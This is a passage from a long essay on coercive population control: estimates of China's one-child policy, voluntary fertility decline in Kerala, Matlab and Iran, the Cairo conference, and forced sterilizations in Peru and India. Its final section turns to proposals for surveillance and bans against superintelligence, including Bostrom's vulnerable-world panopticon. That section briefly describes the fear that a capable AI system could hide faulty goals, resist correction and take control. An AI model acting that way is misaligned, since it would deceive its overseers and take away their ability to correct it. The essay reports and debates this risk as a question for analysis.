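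His objection to South Korea is more serious. South Korea made up three-quarters of the comparison for the one-child policy, and it was in the middle of one of the world's fastest economic booms and fertility declines. On the study's own figures, the synthetic China of 1973 to 1979 was about 2.7 times as rich as the real one. The mix was also unstable. When Gietel-Basten and colleagues tested the tightening of 1991, South Korea dropped out of the comparison and Greece made up 68% of it. The computer calculated the weights by a fixed rule, but people chose the characteristics to match, and the method cannot find a good match if none exists.

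Goodkind also objected that the second comparison measured only what the one-child policy added to the limits already in place. It did, but that was sensible, because China's leaders in 1980 were choosing between one child and two. He then combined the two results, 85 million fewer people and 70 million more, and said they implied that half a century of birth limits had reduced the population by just 15 million. This is a mistake, because the 85 million is a figure for 1979 and leaves out all later descendants. In his own projections, the equivalent group grew from 73 million in 1980 to 122 million in 2015.

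The policy did great harm even though the study found no significant effect on births. "Not significant" means only that the study could not distinguish the effect from zero. Force can also ruin many lives without much changing the national number of births, as happened in India.

### Estimates since 2024

Two studies from 2025 found that the one-child policy did reduce births, by moderate amounts. The economists Hongbin Li and Xinzheng Shi compared women of the Han majority with women from ethnic minorities, most of whom were allowed at least two children. SCCEI's *Fertility Fell Sharply in China Recent Decades*, a summary from a Stanford University research centre, gives their results. The share of women with at least two children fell by 28.7 percentage points during the 1980s. By 1990, about 67% of Han women had a second child, compared with 78% of similar minority women. The policy's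 share of the decline was therefore

11 / 28.7 ≈ 38%

The effect was more than twice as large in cities as in the countryside, and close to zero among women who could not read.

This is probably the most convincing evidence that the policy mattered, because it compares people living in the same country at the same time. The comparison could still be wrong in either direction. Guo and colleagues cite research showing that minorities also had fewer children during the 1970s campaign, partly because they copied their Han neighbours. If that continued, the comparison understates the policy's effect. But if Han families were already shrinking faster than minority families, it overstates the effect.

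Qingfeng Wang (2025), in *Counting the cost*, also used the synthetic control method and estimated that the one-child policy prevented 50 million births. He warned that China's economic growth after 1980 makes it hard to isolate the policy's effect.

When China allowed all couples to have two children from 2016, births rose by only about 744,000 a year, or 4.1%, according to SCCEI's *China’s Fertility Decline Is Driven by What Women Want*. If the old limit had still been preventing 4 million births a year, as in the worked example, lifting it should have raised births by much more.

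But by then the policy may have changed how many children people wanted. VoxChina's *Why Lifting Birth Quotas Cannot Reverse Fertility Decline* reports that women want fewer children in places where births fell most under the earlier restrictions. According to the London School of Economics, researchers who compared people born just before and after 1980 found that being an only child lowers a person's ideal family size by 0.6 to 0.7 children. So some of the low fertility that now looks voluntary may be a delayed effect of force. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh told Hvistendahl that policy and social change were "totally entwined" and that no statistical method could separate them.

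### Size and justification

All these methods except the official study's suggest that Chinese fertility would have fallen substantially even without compulsion. The estimates for the 1970s are also fairly close, with Goodkind finding 73 million fewer people by 1980 and Gietel-Basten and colleagues 85 million, although they used different comparisons. The estimates differ mostly on the one-child policy, for which the defensible figures for 2015 range from roughly zero to about 240 million fewer people. An estimate of 400 million requires a sharp rise in fertility for which nobody has found a precedent.

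Wang and colleagues think demographers should not estimate the number of prevented births at all. Their reasons are that scholars don't measure plagues and famines by the population growth they prevented, as if that were an achievement, and that officials had used the 400 million figure to defend the policy. Wang and Cai asked the journal *Demography* to withdraw Goodkind's article. Goodkind answered that researchers routinely estimate how famines affect populations and should treat birth limits the same way. He is right that measuring an effect does not endorse it, and people need an estimate of what the one-child policy did to judge whether it worked.

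A large effect would establish only one premise of the emergency argument, that the drastic measure works. It would also mean that the policy did more harm, since parents wanted many of the children it prevented them from having. If the effect was small, the policy failed at its own goal, and officials forced millions of women to have abortions and sterilizations for little reduction in births.

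## Falling birth rates without force in Kerala and elsewhere

The economist Amartya Sen thought Kerala disproved the claim, made by both India's health minister and China's leaders, that voluntary methods would take too long. The state, on India's south-west coast, had 29 million people in 1991 and a lower average income than India as a whole. Its government had never limited how many children people could have, but its birth rate was slightly lower than China's.

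### Sen's comparison with China

Sen set out the comparison in *Population: Delusion and Reality* (1994) and *Fertility and Coercion* (1996). He started from 1979, when China was introducing the one-child limit, and also included Kerala's neighbour Tamil Nadu. The table gives total fertility rates.

| | 1979 | 1991 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala | 3.0 | 1.8 | 40% |
| Tamil Nadu | 3.5 | 2.2 | 37% |
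| China | 2.8 | 2.0 | 29% |

He added that Kerala had avoided the harm China's policy did to girls. In China, 33 of every thousand girls died in infancy, compared with 28 of every thousand boys. In Kerala, the figures were 16 for girls and 17 for boys.

*Understanding Below-replacement Fertility in Kerala, India* supports the Kerala figures, giving official fertility rates of 2.8 for 1981 and 1.8 for 1991. China's figure for 1991 is less certain. Surveys put it at 1.65, but Chinese experts distrusted them. If the surveys were right, China's rate fell by 41%, about as much as Kerala's.

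The choice of starting year matters more. In 1971 Kerala's rate was about 4.1 and China's was above five, so China's fell further over the two decades. Most of that fall came during the "later, longer, fewer" campaign, which was also coercive. Starting in 1979 is fair for testing whether China needed the one-child limit on top of its earlier measures, but less fair as support for Sen's broader claim, in *Population policy* (1997), that cooperation often works "much faster" than coercion.

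### How schooling and child survival lower births

Sen thought Kerala's women had fewer children because their lives had changed. In 1991 about 86% of them could read, compared with 68% of women in China and 39% in India as a whole. A girl who stays at school marries later and can earn more, so each child costs her more in lost wages. She is also likely to send her own children to school, where they cost money instead of earning it. For these reasons she wants fewer children. Schooling can also help her have only as many as she wants, because it helps her use contraception and argue with a husband or mother-in-law who wants more.

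Child survival mattered too. In 1981, 110 of every thousand babies in India died before their first birthday, but only 37 in Kerala. For a couple who stopped at two children, the chance of losing at least one in infancy was

India: 1 − 0.890² ≈ 21%

Kerala: 1 − 0.963² ≈ 7%

By 1991 the risk in Kerala was about 3%, so stopping at two had become fairly safe.

Paid work gives women their own income and makes them less dependent on sons in old age. Women bear the pain and danger of childbirth, so they tend to have fewer children when they have more say in the decision. These reasons only partly fit Kerala. The Nairs, an influential community there, traditionally passed property through the female line, but the 1991 census counted a smaller share of women as workers in Kerala than in India as a whole.

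Contraception mainly lets couples stop at the number of children they want. Kerala had 238 family planning clinics in 1963 and 1,688 in 1970, according to The Quint.

Sen also had evidence from outside Kerala. In 1995, Mamta Murthi, Anne-Catherine Guio and Jean Drèze used the 1981 census to compare 296 Indian districts. Fertility was lower where more women could read and where more women worked, while men's literacy and urbanization made little difference. Because they compared districts at a single date, they could not rule out that valuing women more led some places both to educate girls and to have smaller families.

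### Vasectomy camps and Tamil Nadu

Kerala's example is hard to copy. The rulers of Travancore, the princely state that covered much of what is now southern Kerala, had promoted schooling since the early nineteenth century, and fertility began to fall well before the 1970s. A government that expects famine within ten years can't wait a century for schooling to lower birth rates.

Kerala's decline also involved more pressure than Sen suggested. Besides restricting maternity leave, the state held a mass vasectomy camp in Ernakulam district in November 1970. Other states soon copied it, as Gandotra describes in *Mass Vasectomy Camp*. Men who had the operation received cash and food worth about a month's income, according to de Silva and Tenreyro in *Population-Control Policies and Fertility Convergence* (2017). The payments continued for years. *A Bizarre Medley*, a round-up of Indian family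 planning schemes, describes a later two-month campaign, apparently in the 1980s, in which Kerala paid women 170 rupees and promised a publicly funded tour to the head of the district with the most registered operations.

An opinion article in The Hindu says surgeons performed 64,000 vasectomies in one month-long camp, and gives the Ernakulam campaign most of the credit for slowing Kerala's population growth. The operations alone could not have done this. At the American embassy's estimate of 1.5 births prevented by each sterilization, they averted

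64,000 × 1.5 ≈ 96,000 births

over many years, in a state with about 660,000 births a year. The camps may have changed attitudes too, as the article argues, but births were already falling before they opened. So the payments make it wrong to call Kerala's programme purely voluntary, though they probably explain little of the decline.

Tamil Nadu is a better test of whether other places could do the same. About half of its women could read in 1991, and its infant mortality was more than three times Kerala's, but its fertility fell almost as quickly. Sen credited an active family planning programme, high female employment and schooling that was good by Indian standards. Tamil Nadu's record shows that fertility can fall fast without Kerala's level of development, but not that a programme can do without payments, because the state, formerly Madras, had been the first to pay people to be sterilized.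 In Uttar Pradesh, where police had forced men to have vasectomies during the Emergency, women were still having about five children each in 1991.

### The Matlab experiment

An experiment in Bangladesh shows more clearly what family planning services can do by themselves. In October 1977 an international health research centre began sending women to homes in about half of the 149 villages of Matlab, a poor rural area of roughly 200,000 people. These were married, educated local women who used contraception themselves. They visited every married woman of childbearing age once a fortnight and offered pills, condoms, injections and intrauterine devices. The other villages had only the ordinary government services.

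*Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* (Pritchett, 1994) reports that contraceptive use in the visited villages rose from 7% to 33% within 18 months. By 1980 their total fertility rate was 5.1, compared with 6.7 in the other villages. *Family Planning as an Investment in Development* (Joshi and Schultz, 2007) found a smaller fertility gap of about 15% by 1982, which lasted until 1996.

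The researchers put the visited villages in one block and the others next to it, rather than assigning villages at random, so that contraceptives and advice would be less likely to spread between them. As a result, anything else that affected only one block, such as a new road, could look like an effect of the visits. But the two blocks had similar fertility at the start, and the gap opened almost as soon as the visits began. This was before the centre started adding health services for mothers and children in 1982, so those services can't explain it.

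In *Thirty-five years later*, Barham, Champion and colleagues (2021) followed 1,820 women to find out how many children they eventually had. The last column adjusts for differences between the women before the programme began.

| Women born | Births, visited villages | Births, other villages | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938–1949 | 6.66 | 7.20 | 0.52 |
| 1950–1961 | 4.95 | 5.72 | 0.67 |
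| 1962–1973 | 3.51 | 4.30 | 0.50 |

These differences are much smaller than the gap of 1.6 births in 1980, because no woman in Matlab spent her whole life under that year's birth rates. The older women had already had several children when the visits began, and the government had extended similar services to the rest of the country by 1989. Some women also used contraception to postpone births they later had.

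Even in the villages without visits, the youngest women had nearly three fewer children than the oldest, a change several times larger than the programme's effect. Michael Koenig and colleagues had found in the 1980s that women in both areas had come to want smaller families, and that this change was no greater in the villages with visits. The visits seem to have worked mainly by helping women have the number of children they already wanted. Barham and colleagues found no lasting benefit to the women's health or income, so the case for such a programme shouldn't rest on a promise to make women richer.

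### Wanted and unwanted births

Pritchett, then an economist at the World Bank, thought Matlab showed how little family planning could achieve. By age 35, a woman would have received more than 300 visits. The basic services for each woman aged 15 to 49 cost about 5% of Bangladesh's income per person, and each birth averted cost about $180, more than an average person's yearly income. He doubted that any country would pay for this nationally. But he also cited research finding that the government's regular programme cost even more per birth averted, and Bangladesh later adopted a cheaper version of the Matlab approach.

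Pritchett's main evidence came from surveys in dozens of poor countries. In Cameroon in 1978, women were having 6.4 children on average and wanted 6.1. In Sri Lanka in 1987, they were having 2.6 and wanted 2.2. Differences in desired fertility accounted for about 90% of the differences in actual fertility, and Pritchett estimated that family planning accounted for at most 5%. In the 17 countries surveyed twice, actual fertility fell by an average of 1.08 births between surveys, and desired fertility fell by 1.32.

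The 90% is probably too high. Pritchett's preferred measure took the births women had actually had and subtracted those beyond the number they said they wanted, so it was bound to be close to the actual birth rate. When he used women's stated ideal number of children instead, it accounted for 65% of the differences. He attributed the lower figure to measurement error, and he got similar results when he corrected for it using women's answers about future births.

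John Bongaarts, of the Population Council, disputed Pritchett's conclusions in 1994. So did Knowles, Akin and Guilkey (1994), in *The Impact of Population Policies*, who agreed that social conditions mattered a great deal but not that programmes mattered little. By the time of Bongaarts's *The Effects of Family Planning Programs on Wanted and Unwanted Fertility* (2021), there were repeated surveys for 54 countries, on average from 1996 to 2014, so he could measure changes directly:

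fall in the total fertility rate: 4.80 − 3.96 = 0.84

fall in unwanted births per woman: 1.00 − 0.66 = 0.34

The fall in unwanted births therefore accounted for about 40% of the decline. The share was 65% in Asia, Latin America and North Africa but only 14% in sub-Saharan Africa.

Bongaarts also explained why unwanted births can stay level even when contraception is preventing many births. A woman who wants eight children has few fertile years left after having them, while a woman who wants two may have 20. If both have one unwanted child, contraception or abortion has prevented far more births for the second woman. Pritchett answered that women who want small families will find contraception whether or not a government programme supplies it. That may be true in a city with pharmacies, but it was much less true in Matlab, where custom kept most women close to home.

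Bongaarts estimated that family planning programmes had lowered fertility by an average of 0.84 births per woman in 30 African countries, compared with 1.04 for women's schooling. The estimate for programmes may be too high, because he calculated each programme's strength from the same surveys as the fertility rates. His score therefore reflects both what the government did and how many women chose to use contraception.

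### Credit for the global decline

De Silva and Tenreyro, economists at the London School of Economics, credited population programmes with a central role in the worldwide decline in birth rates. Richer countries have fewer births, but in 2013 women had about two fewer children than women in equally rich countries had in 1960. If the relationship between income and births had not changed since 1960, women would have had about four children each at the average income of 2013, but the actual world rate was 2.5. They thought much of the difference was due to the programmes, which supplied contraceptives and promoted small families through slogans, radio and television.

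Fertility fell further in countries that spent more on family planning, even after they allowed for changes in income, schooling, urbanization and infant mortality. In the 37 countries with enough data, de Silva and Tenreyro's estimates imply that doubling spending per person went with an extra fall of

0.43 × ln 2 ≈ 0.3 births per woman

They acknowledged that this doesn't prove spending caused the fall, since governments may spend more where couples already want fewer children. In *The fall in global fertility* (2020), they simulated the decline with a mathematical model and found that it would have been much more gradual without campaigns to change how many children people thought normal. Brazil's experience suggests that this persuasion doesn't have to come from the state. Its military government opposed birth control in the 1970s, but private groups supplied contraceptives, and fertility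 fell faster in regions that received a television network whose soap operas featured small, glamorous families.

Their definition of a population programme covers everything from Brazilian clinics to forced abortion in China, so they can't say how much of the decline voluntary methods caused. But even if programmes caused most of the global decline, that wouldn't show that force was necessary. By 2013, 160 governments directly supported family planning, and very few had ever set a compulsory limit on births. The emergency argument depends on voluntary measures failing, and every birth averted by free contraceptives or a radio campaign is evidence that they work. Pritchett's view doesn't support force either, because governments can change how many children women want by educating girls.

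Iran's experience weakens the argument that coercion lowers birth rates faster. China's total fertility rate fell by about three births in the 1970s alone. Thailand's fell very quickly without compulsion, from 4.3 to 2.2 between 1975 and 1987, but not as quickly as China's. Iran's fell from 5.5 in 1988 to 2.8 in 1996, according to *The Fertility Transition in Iran* (2009) by Mohammad Jalal Abbasi-Shavazi, Peter McDonald and Meimanat Hosseini-Chavoshi. That is about a third of a birth per year, the same pace as China's. After 1988 Iran's government offered free contraception through a network of rural clinics that also cared for mothers and children. It did withdraw maternity leave and some other benefits for fourth and later children, but only from 1993, when the rate had already been falling for several years.

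## The 1994 Cairo conference and the abuses that followed it

In September 1994, delegations from 179 states met in Cairo for the UN's International Conference on Population and Development. They agreed that family planning programmes should serve the people who use them, and that governments should stop giving health workers quotas of patients to recruit. In 1996 Peru's government launched a sterilization campaign that used quotas. India's government dropped its national targets that year, but women kept dying after operations in its sterilization camps.

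### From Bucharest to Cairo

The United States went to the UN's 1974 population conference in Bucharest hoping for a plan with numerical goals for slowing growth. Many poor countries replied that they needed development and fairer trade first. India's Karan Singh summed up this argument by saying that development was the best contraceptive. The final plan affirmed that "couples and individuals" had a right to decide how many children to have. That right gave them little protection, since Singh announced India's sterilization policy less than two years later.

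John D. Rockefeller III of the Population Council surprised other donors at Bucharest by calling for a thorough rethink of family planning, with much more attention to the position of women. Joan Dunlop and Adrienne Germain, who helped him prepare the speech, later led the International Women's Health Coalition, an American organization that supported women's groups in poor countries.

By the next conference, in Mexico City in 1984, the two sides had largely swapped positions. Many poor countries now wanted help with family planning, while the Reagan administration called population growth a "neutral" phenomenon and stopped funding foreign organizations that performed or promoted abortion. Feminists and family planning organizations now had a common opponent, though they still distrusted each other. Women's groups in countries such as Bangladesh, Brazil and India had spent years recording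 what happened in clinics that had targets to meet. They wanted contraception, but with a choice of methods, proper medical care and the freedom to refuse.

A 1994 paper helped bring the family planning and feminist movements together. *Seeking Common Ground*, by Steven Sinding, John Ross and Allan Rosenfield, compared governments' targets for contraceptive use with surveys of women who wanted to delay or stop childbearing but were not using contraception. In most of the countries it covered, supplying those women would raise contraceptive use by more than the target required. If that was right, family planners could give up targets and still expect population growth to slow, and feminists could support larger programmes without accepting pressure on women. Nafis Sadik, the Pakistani doctor who ran the Cairo conference for the UN, favoured this bargain, and it shaped the final text.

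### What governments agreed

The United Nations' *Programme of Action of the International Conference on Population and Development* (1994) sets no target for population. Its drafters did expect voluntary measures to keep growth below the UN's central projection, which was 7.5 billion people in about 20 years. The actual total in 2015 was about 7.4 billion. On the methods that governments could use, the delegates agreed to the following:

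| Subject | What governments agreed |
|---|---|
| Coercion | It has "no part to play" |
| Consent | Governments "are urged" to monitor services, prevent abuses and secure informed consent |
| Targets | Governments may have demographic goals, but should not impose them on health workers as quotas of clients |
| Incentives and disincentives | Governments "are encouraged" to rely mostly on education and voluntary measures instead |

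The commitments at the bottom of the table are much weaker than those at the top. A government that put slightly more effort into education than into cash payments would arguably comply with the last one. The rule on targets was the most useful in practice, given what quotas had led officials to do in India and China. The delegates also agreed that a lack of development could not justify restricting human rights, which was nearly the opposite of what Indira Gandhi had argued in 1976.

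Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, argued against force on practical grounds, telling the delegates that compulsion might seem to succeed at first but could hold a programme back once people found it unacceptable. This fairly describes what happened to vasectomy in India after 1977.

Delegates adopted the Programme by acclamation, and because it is not a treaty, no parliament had to ratify it. They stated that it created no new human rights and that each country had a "sovereign right" to carry it out according to its own laws and priorities. China joined the consensus while its officials still required permits for births. But the delegates also affirmed that existing human rights standards applied to population programmes, and some of those standards were in treaties that governments had already ratified. Women in Peru later relied on such treaties.

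### The Vatican, feminists and family planners

The Holy See had refused to join the consensus at Bucharest and Mexico City, but in Cairo it joined in part. In a statement printed in the United Nations report of the conference, it praised the "affirmations against all forms of coercion" but rejected the chapters on reproductive health, mainly because of abortion. The Programme included abortion in basic health care where national law allowed it, so the Holy See had grounds for its complaint. However, the delegates also agreed that no government should promote abortion as a method of family planning, and they left its legality to each country.

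Guatemala entered a reservation on the whole chapter about reproductive rights. Egypt wanted to delete "individuals" from the phrase "couples and individuals" because it thought the rights belonged to married couples. The deletion would have weakened the protection against coercion, since unmarried women would not have been covered and a wife could have lost her protection if her husband agreed to an operation on her behalf.

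Some feminists thought the Programme was too weak. Betsy Hartmann, who had reported on sterilization and relief wheat in Bangladesh, argued that population agencies had learned to speak of women's rights while still aiming to lower births among the poor. Feminists from poor countries also complained that debt and spending cuts were closing the clinics these rights depended on. The delegates had recommended user fees as one source of money, with safeguards for people who could not pay.

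Many family planning specialists had the opposite complaint. They thought the conference had given contraception too little prominence among its many goals, and that donors lost interest once nobody was warning them about population growth. In 2006 John Cleland and colleagues wrote in *The Lancet* that family planning had become a lower international priority.

The money did fall. According to UN figures, donors gave about $720 million for family planning in 1995 and about $340 million in 2007, before adjusting for inflation. Its share of all population aid dropped from 55% to about 5%. But the Cairo delegates had planned for the reverse. Their budget for 2000 was $17 billion from all sources, of which family planning was to get

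10.2 / 17.0 = 60%

and its share was to rise slightly by 2015. They asked donors for $5.7 billion of the total for 2000 and received about $2.6 billion.

Other causes explain the fall better. AIDS killed far more people than the delegates had expected, and the share of population aid that went to HIV and other sexually transmitted infections rose from 9% in 1995 to about 75% in 2007. Most of this was new money rather than money diverted from family planning, but donors' attention did shift to AIDS. In the United States, a new Republican majority in Congress cut population aid by about a third in 1996. Family planners have a better case that Cairo left them without a simple message. Even so, funding recovered after a 2012 summit in London, where donors promised to supply 120 million more women with contraceptives. Some feminists worried that this promise was another target.

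### Peru's quotas

Peru's delegation told the Cairo conference that parents had a right to "choose freely and voluntarily the number and the spacing of their children", as well as their method of family planning. A year later, at the UN women's conference in Beijing, President Alberto Fujimori presented family planning as a matter of fairness to poor women and criticized the Catholic Church for opposing it. Peru had just legalized sterilization as contraception. According to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Caso Celia vs. Perú* (2025), a 1992 health manual had already allowed sterilization in cases of "reproductive risk", which made it easier for medical staff to decide on a woman's behalf.

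Peru's National Programme for Reproductive Health and Family Planning began in 1996. Many Peruvian women wanted family planning. In a survey that year, women were having about 3.5 children on average and wanted about 2.2. But the government set sterilization quotas for health workers and rewarded them for meeting the quotas. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Caso Ramos Durand y otros vs. Perú* (2026), an official summary of the court's judgment, describes how officials offered women benefits in return for the operation or warned them of unproven health risks. The court concluded that the policy was directed from the highest levels of the state and aimed mainly at poor, rural and Indigenous women.

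Peru's ombudsman counted about 272,000 women and 22,000 men sterilized. *What Happens When Transitional Justice Leaves Victims of Reproductive Violence Behind* (Santana Sánchez, 2026) gives the court's figures of 314,605 women and 24,563 men. Nobody knows how many of them truly agreed. By the ombudsman's count, surgeons sterilized about 110,000 women in 1997 and about 26,000 in 1998, after journalists and women's groups had exposed the abuses. The reports must have frightened away some women who wanted the operation, but the sudden drop suggests that pressure accounted for a large share of the earlier total.

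Celia Ramos was 34 and had three daughters, aged ten, eight and five. In June 1997 she went to the health post in her village in northern Peru for dental treatment. Nurses then came to her home repeatedly to persuade her to have a tubal ligation. On 3 July staff operated on her in the health post, which they had turned into a temporary operating room without the equipment or drugs to handle an emergency. She had a severe allergic reaction, and staff took about half an hour to move her to intensive care in a private clinic. She died 19 days later. The state paid for her treatment and an immediate burial, and nobody performed an autopsy.

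### Inquiries and judgments in Peru

Women's groups found the abuses first, and Giulia Tamayo, a lawyer working with the women's rights network CLADEM, collected testimony from rural women. The ombudsman began publishing reports in 1998, and the health ministry responded by requiring two counselling sessions and a 72-hour wait before any sterilization. The American government had helped fund family planning in Peru, and in October 1998 Congress passed the Tiahrt Amendment. It barred family planning projects that received American money from setting quotas for health workers or paying people to accept a method. Officials who ignored the amendment risked losing American funding, while the Cairo Programme had no such penalty.

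Criminal investigations achieved much less. Prosecutors closed the Ramos case in December 1997, partly because her husband had signed a settlement. The ombudsman said that closing it was illegal and that the operation had caused her death. Prosecutors opened a wider investigation in 2002, shelved it in 2009, reopened it in 2011 and shelved it again in 2016. According to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, a senior prosecutor's office ordered charges against Fujimori and others in 2018 over the cases of five women, including Ramos. A court later annulled the order opening the criminal proceedings, and Fujimori died in September 2024 without facing trial for the sterilizations. Peru's truth commission, which investigated the violence of 1980 to 2000, had left the sterilizations out of its report.

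In October 2024 the UN Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women ruled on a complaint by five women whom health workers in Peru had sterilized in 1996 and 1997. Scoop's *Peru* (2024) reports that the committee found the country's policy amounted to sex-based violence and to discrimination, particularly against Indigenous, rural and poor women. The committee added that widespread or systematic forced sterilization "could constitute a crime against humanity", according to JusticeInfo's *UN committee urges Peru to compensate forced sterilisation victims*. The committee urged Peru to set up a reparations programme, but its decisions are not binding.

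The Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided the Ramos case on 25 November 2025 and announced its ruling on 5 March 2026. Part of the dispute was about a consent form that Ramos had signed two days before the operation. The government had said that flooding in 1998 had presumably ruined her medical records. Just before the hearing in May 2025, it produced the form from a prosecutors' file of more than 875 volumes, according to the court's judgment (2025). The judges held that the signature did not amount to consent, because staff had pressured her and had not properly explained the risks or the alternatives.

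Santana Sánchez writes that this was the first court to use the term "reproductive violence". The judges also called forced sterilization a gross human rights violation, so a state cannot avoid investigating it by arguing that too much time has passed. This matters because Peru passed a law in 2024 to stop prosecutions for crimes against humanity committed before July 2002. The Global Justice Center's *Amicus Brief Celia Ramos v. Peru* (2025) had argued that the campaign was a crime against humanity, but the court declined to rule on this. It ordered Peru to advance the investigation, adopt new rules on consent and create a reparations policy for the people on its official register of victims. It is doubtful that Peru will comply, since its government defied the same court in December 2023 by releasing Fujimori from prison, where he was serving a sentence for other crimes.

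The campaign also harmed people who had never been sterilized. In *Policy-Making, Trust and the Demand for Public Services* (2025), Zejcirovic, León-Ciliotta and Fernandez found that after the allegations became public, people in the affected areas used less contraception and fewer medical services of all kinds, including care in pregnancy and childbirth. Children's health worsened, and the effects lasted at least 17 years. Disappointed supporters of Fujimori's government accounted for most of the change, which suggests that people reacted to a betrayal of trust. Sterilization itself might reduce the demand for other contraceptives, but it cannot explain why women who were still having children avoided clinics. Similarly, Pelras and Renk found that vaccination fell in India after the Emergency.

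### India without national targets

India's government ended its national targets for contraception in April 1996, after a trial in Kerala, Tamil Nadu and some districts elsewhere. Officials were supposed to base their plans on what local couples said they needed. The total fertility rate continued to fall, from 3.4 in a survey of 1992–93 to 2.0 in 2019–21, so India evidently did not need national targets to lower fertility. But many states gave their health workers "expected levels of achievement", which could work in much the same way as targets.

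The camps continued too. On the night of 7 January 2012, a single surgeon sterilized 53 women in a school in Araria district, Bihar, between eight and ten o'clock. That allowed

120 / 53 ≈ 2.3 minutes per woman

The women lay on school desks while he worked by torchlight and without running water. A state inquiry judged the camp a success, apart from some expired medicine. Devika Biswas, a health activist from the district, investigated for herself and petitioned the Supreme Court.

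While the court was considering her petition, health officials in Bilaspur district, Chhattisgarh, held sterilization camps on 8 and 10 November 2014. Surgeons operated on 137 women, and 13 of them died. On the first day, one surgeon sterilized 83 women in a few hours, although government rules allowed him only 30 a day. The haste may not have caused the deaths, because an antibiotic given to the women, Ciprocin 500, came under suspicion. Five people who had not had surgery also died after apparently taking it. But fewer women would have received the tablets if officials had not gathered so many for surgery at once.

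Justice Madan Lokur (2016), in *Devika Biswas vs Union Of India*, noted that 363 people had died after sterilizations between 2010 and 2013. India was then performing more than four million of these operations a year, so the reported death rate was roughly one in 35,000, far lower than in 1975–77. The true rate was probably higher, because few states seem to have investigated the deaths. About 97% of the patients in 2012–13 were women.

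Lokur held that the constitutional right to life includes a right to reproductive health, and that people must be able to decide about sterilization without any form of coercion. He rejected the central government's argument that the camps were the states' responsibility, partly because the 42nd Amendment had made family planning a shared responsibility. He ordered the government to end the camps within three years and to strengthen local health centres to take their place. Doctors had to explain the operation in the patient's own language and allow about an hour for a change of mind, compared with 72 hours in Peru. States also had to publish yearly reports on deaths and inquiries.

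He was much less strict about targets. He accepted that states seemed to be setting them informally, and that health workers might force people into surgery to meet them. Yet he left it to the "good sense" of the states to stop setting targets. This was the weakest part of the judgment, because the targets gave officials a reason to break the other rules. NAMHHR (2016), an alliance for maternal health, reported that Indian health activists also doubted the camps would end on time without a detailed plan.

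Some things have improved. In 2017 the government began offering free injectable contraceptives at public clinics, which gave women another reversible method. In 2020 it opposed a petition to the Supreme Court for a national two-child limit, citing the Cairo Programme and arguing that coercion was counterproductive. But that February, officials in Madhya Pradesh threatened male health workers with loss of pay or compulsory retirement if they failed to recruit at least one man for sterilization. The state withdrew the order after newspapers reported it. Sterilization remains by far the most common contraceptive method in India. In 2019–21, 38% of married women relied on it, slightly more than in 2015–16. In August 2022, about three years after the deadline for ending the camps, four women died after operations at a camp in Telangana where surgeons had sterilized 34 women in one day.

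## Proposals for surveillance, force and bans in AI risk writing

Governments carried out the population programmes, so anyone can examine the results, but the most drastic measures against superintelligence are still proposals, mostly from people who think it could kill everyone. Their fear starts with the way companies build AI, which is to run a training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than to write the rules it follows. Nobody can reliably read the system's goals from those numbers or set the goals directly. People can correct a weak system that turns out to have the wrong goals, but they fear that one much more capable than humans might hide the fault, resist correction and take control, and that people would not get a second try.

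Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause an outcome as bad as human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. Asked to suppose that AI could outperform people at every task, 38% of them saw at least a 10% chance of such an outcome. The median was 5%. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, has said 20%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. All these figures are judgements, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

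### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, and the rest have been grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom imagined a world in which anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thought people had avoided this through luck, since nobody knew in advance that atomic bombs would need materials that are hard to produce.

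Bostrom hypothesized that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than 50% lasting over a decade. At present no state can reliably stop every individual from breaking the law, and no world body can reliably make states cooperate. He thought a general defence would require both abilities.

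Bostrom illustrated the first with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record all the time. Software flags suspicious behaviour to officers, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. He suggested the system would cost about $140 per person a year, which for 8.2 billion people comes to about $1.15 trillion, or around 1% of world output. A world authority would have grounds to compel any state that refused, even one whose constitution protected privacy.

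The coercion would therefore fall on everybody, although the danger comes from very few people. Bostrom found it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy. Suppose the figure is exactly one in a million, and the system catches all of them but also wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000:

real attackers: 8.2 billion / 1,000,000 = 8,200

innocent people flagged: 8.2 billion / 10,000 = 820,000

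Officers would have to deal with a hundred innocent people for each attacker. Bostrom expected that after the loss of a few cities, the public would accept a similar ratio and even support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If one person in a billion does, the system would be searching for eight people worldwide.

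Bostrom warned that such a system could help despots survive and make people afraid to hold unpopular opinions, and that a bad world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He left open whether the hypothesis was true and whether the remedies would be desirable overall. But he argued that a government might get only days or hours of warning, so it might have to build the system beforehand and keep it on standby. This version of the emergency argument sets no date, so people could never see that it was wrong, as they could with Ehrlich's when his nine years ran out. However many decades passed without a catastrophe, the next invention might still be the black ball.

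Bostrom's case for watching everyone also applies poorly to AI, at least for now, because it concerns weapons that one person could make from ordinary materials. Companies need thousands of specialized chips to train the most powerful AI systems, so an authority could inspect data centres and leave most people alone.

### Airstrikes on data centres

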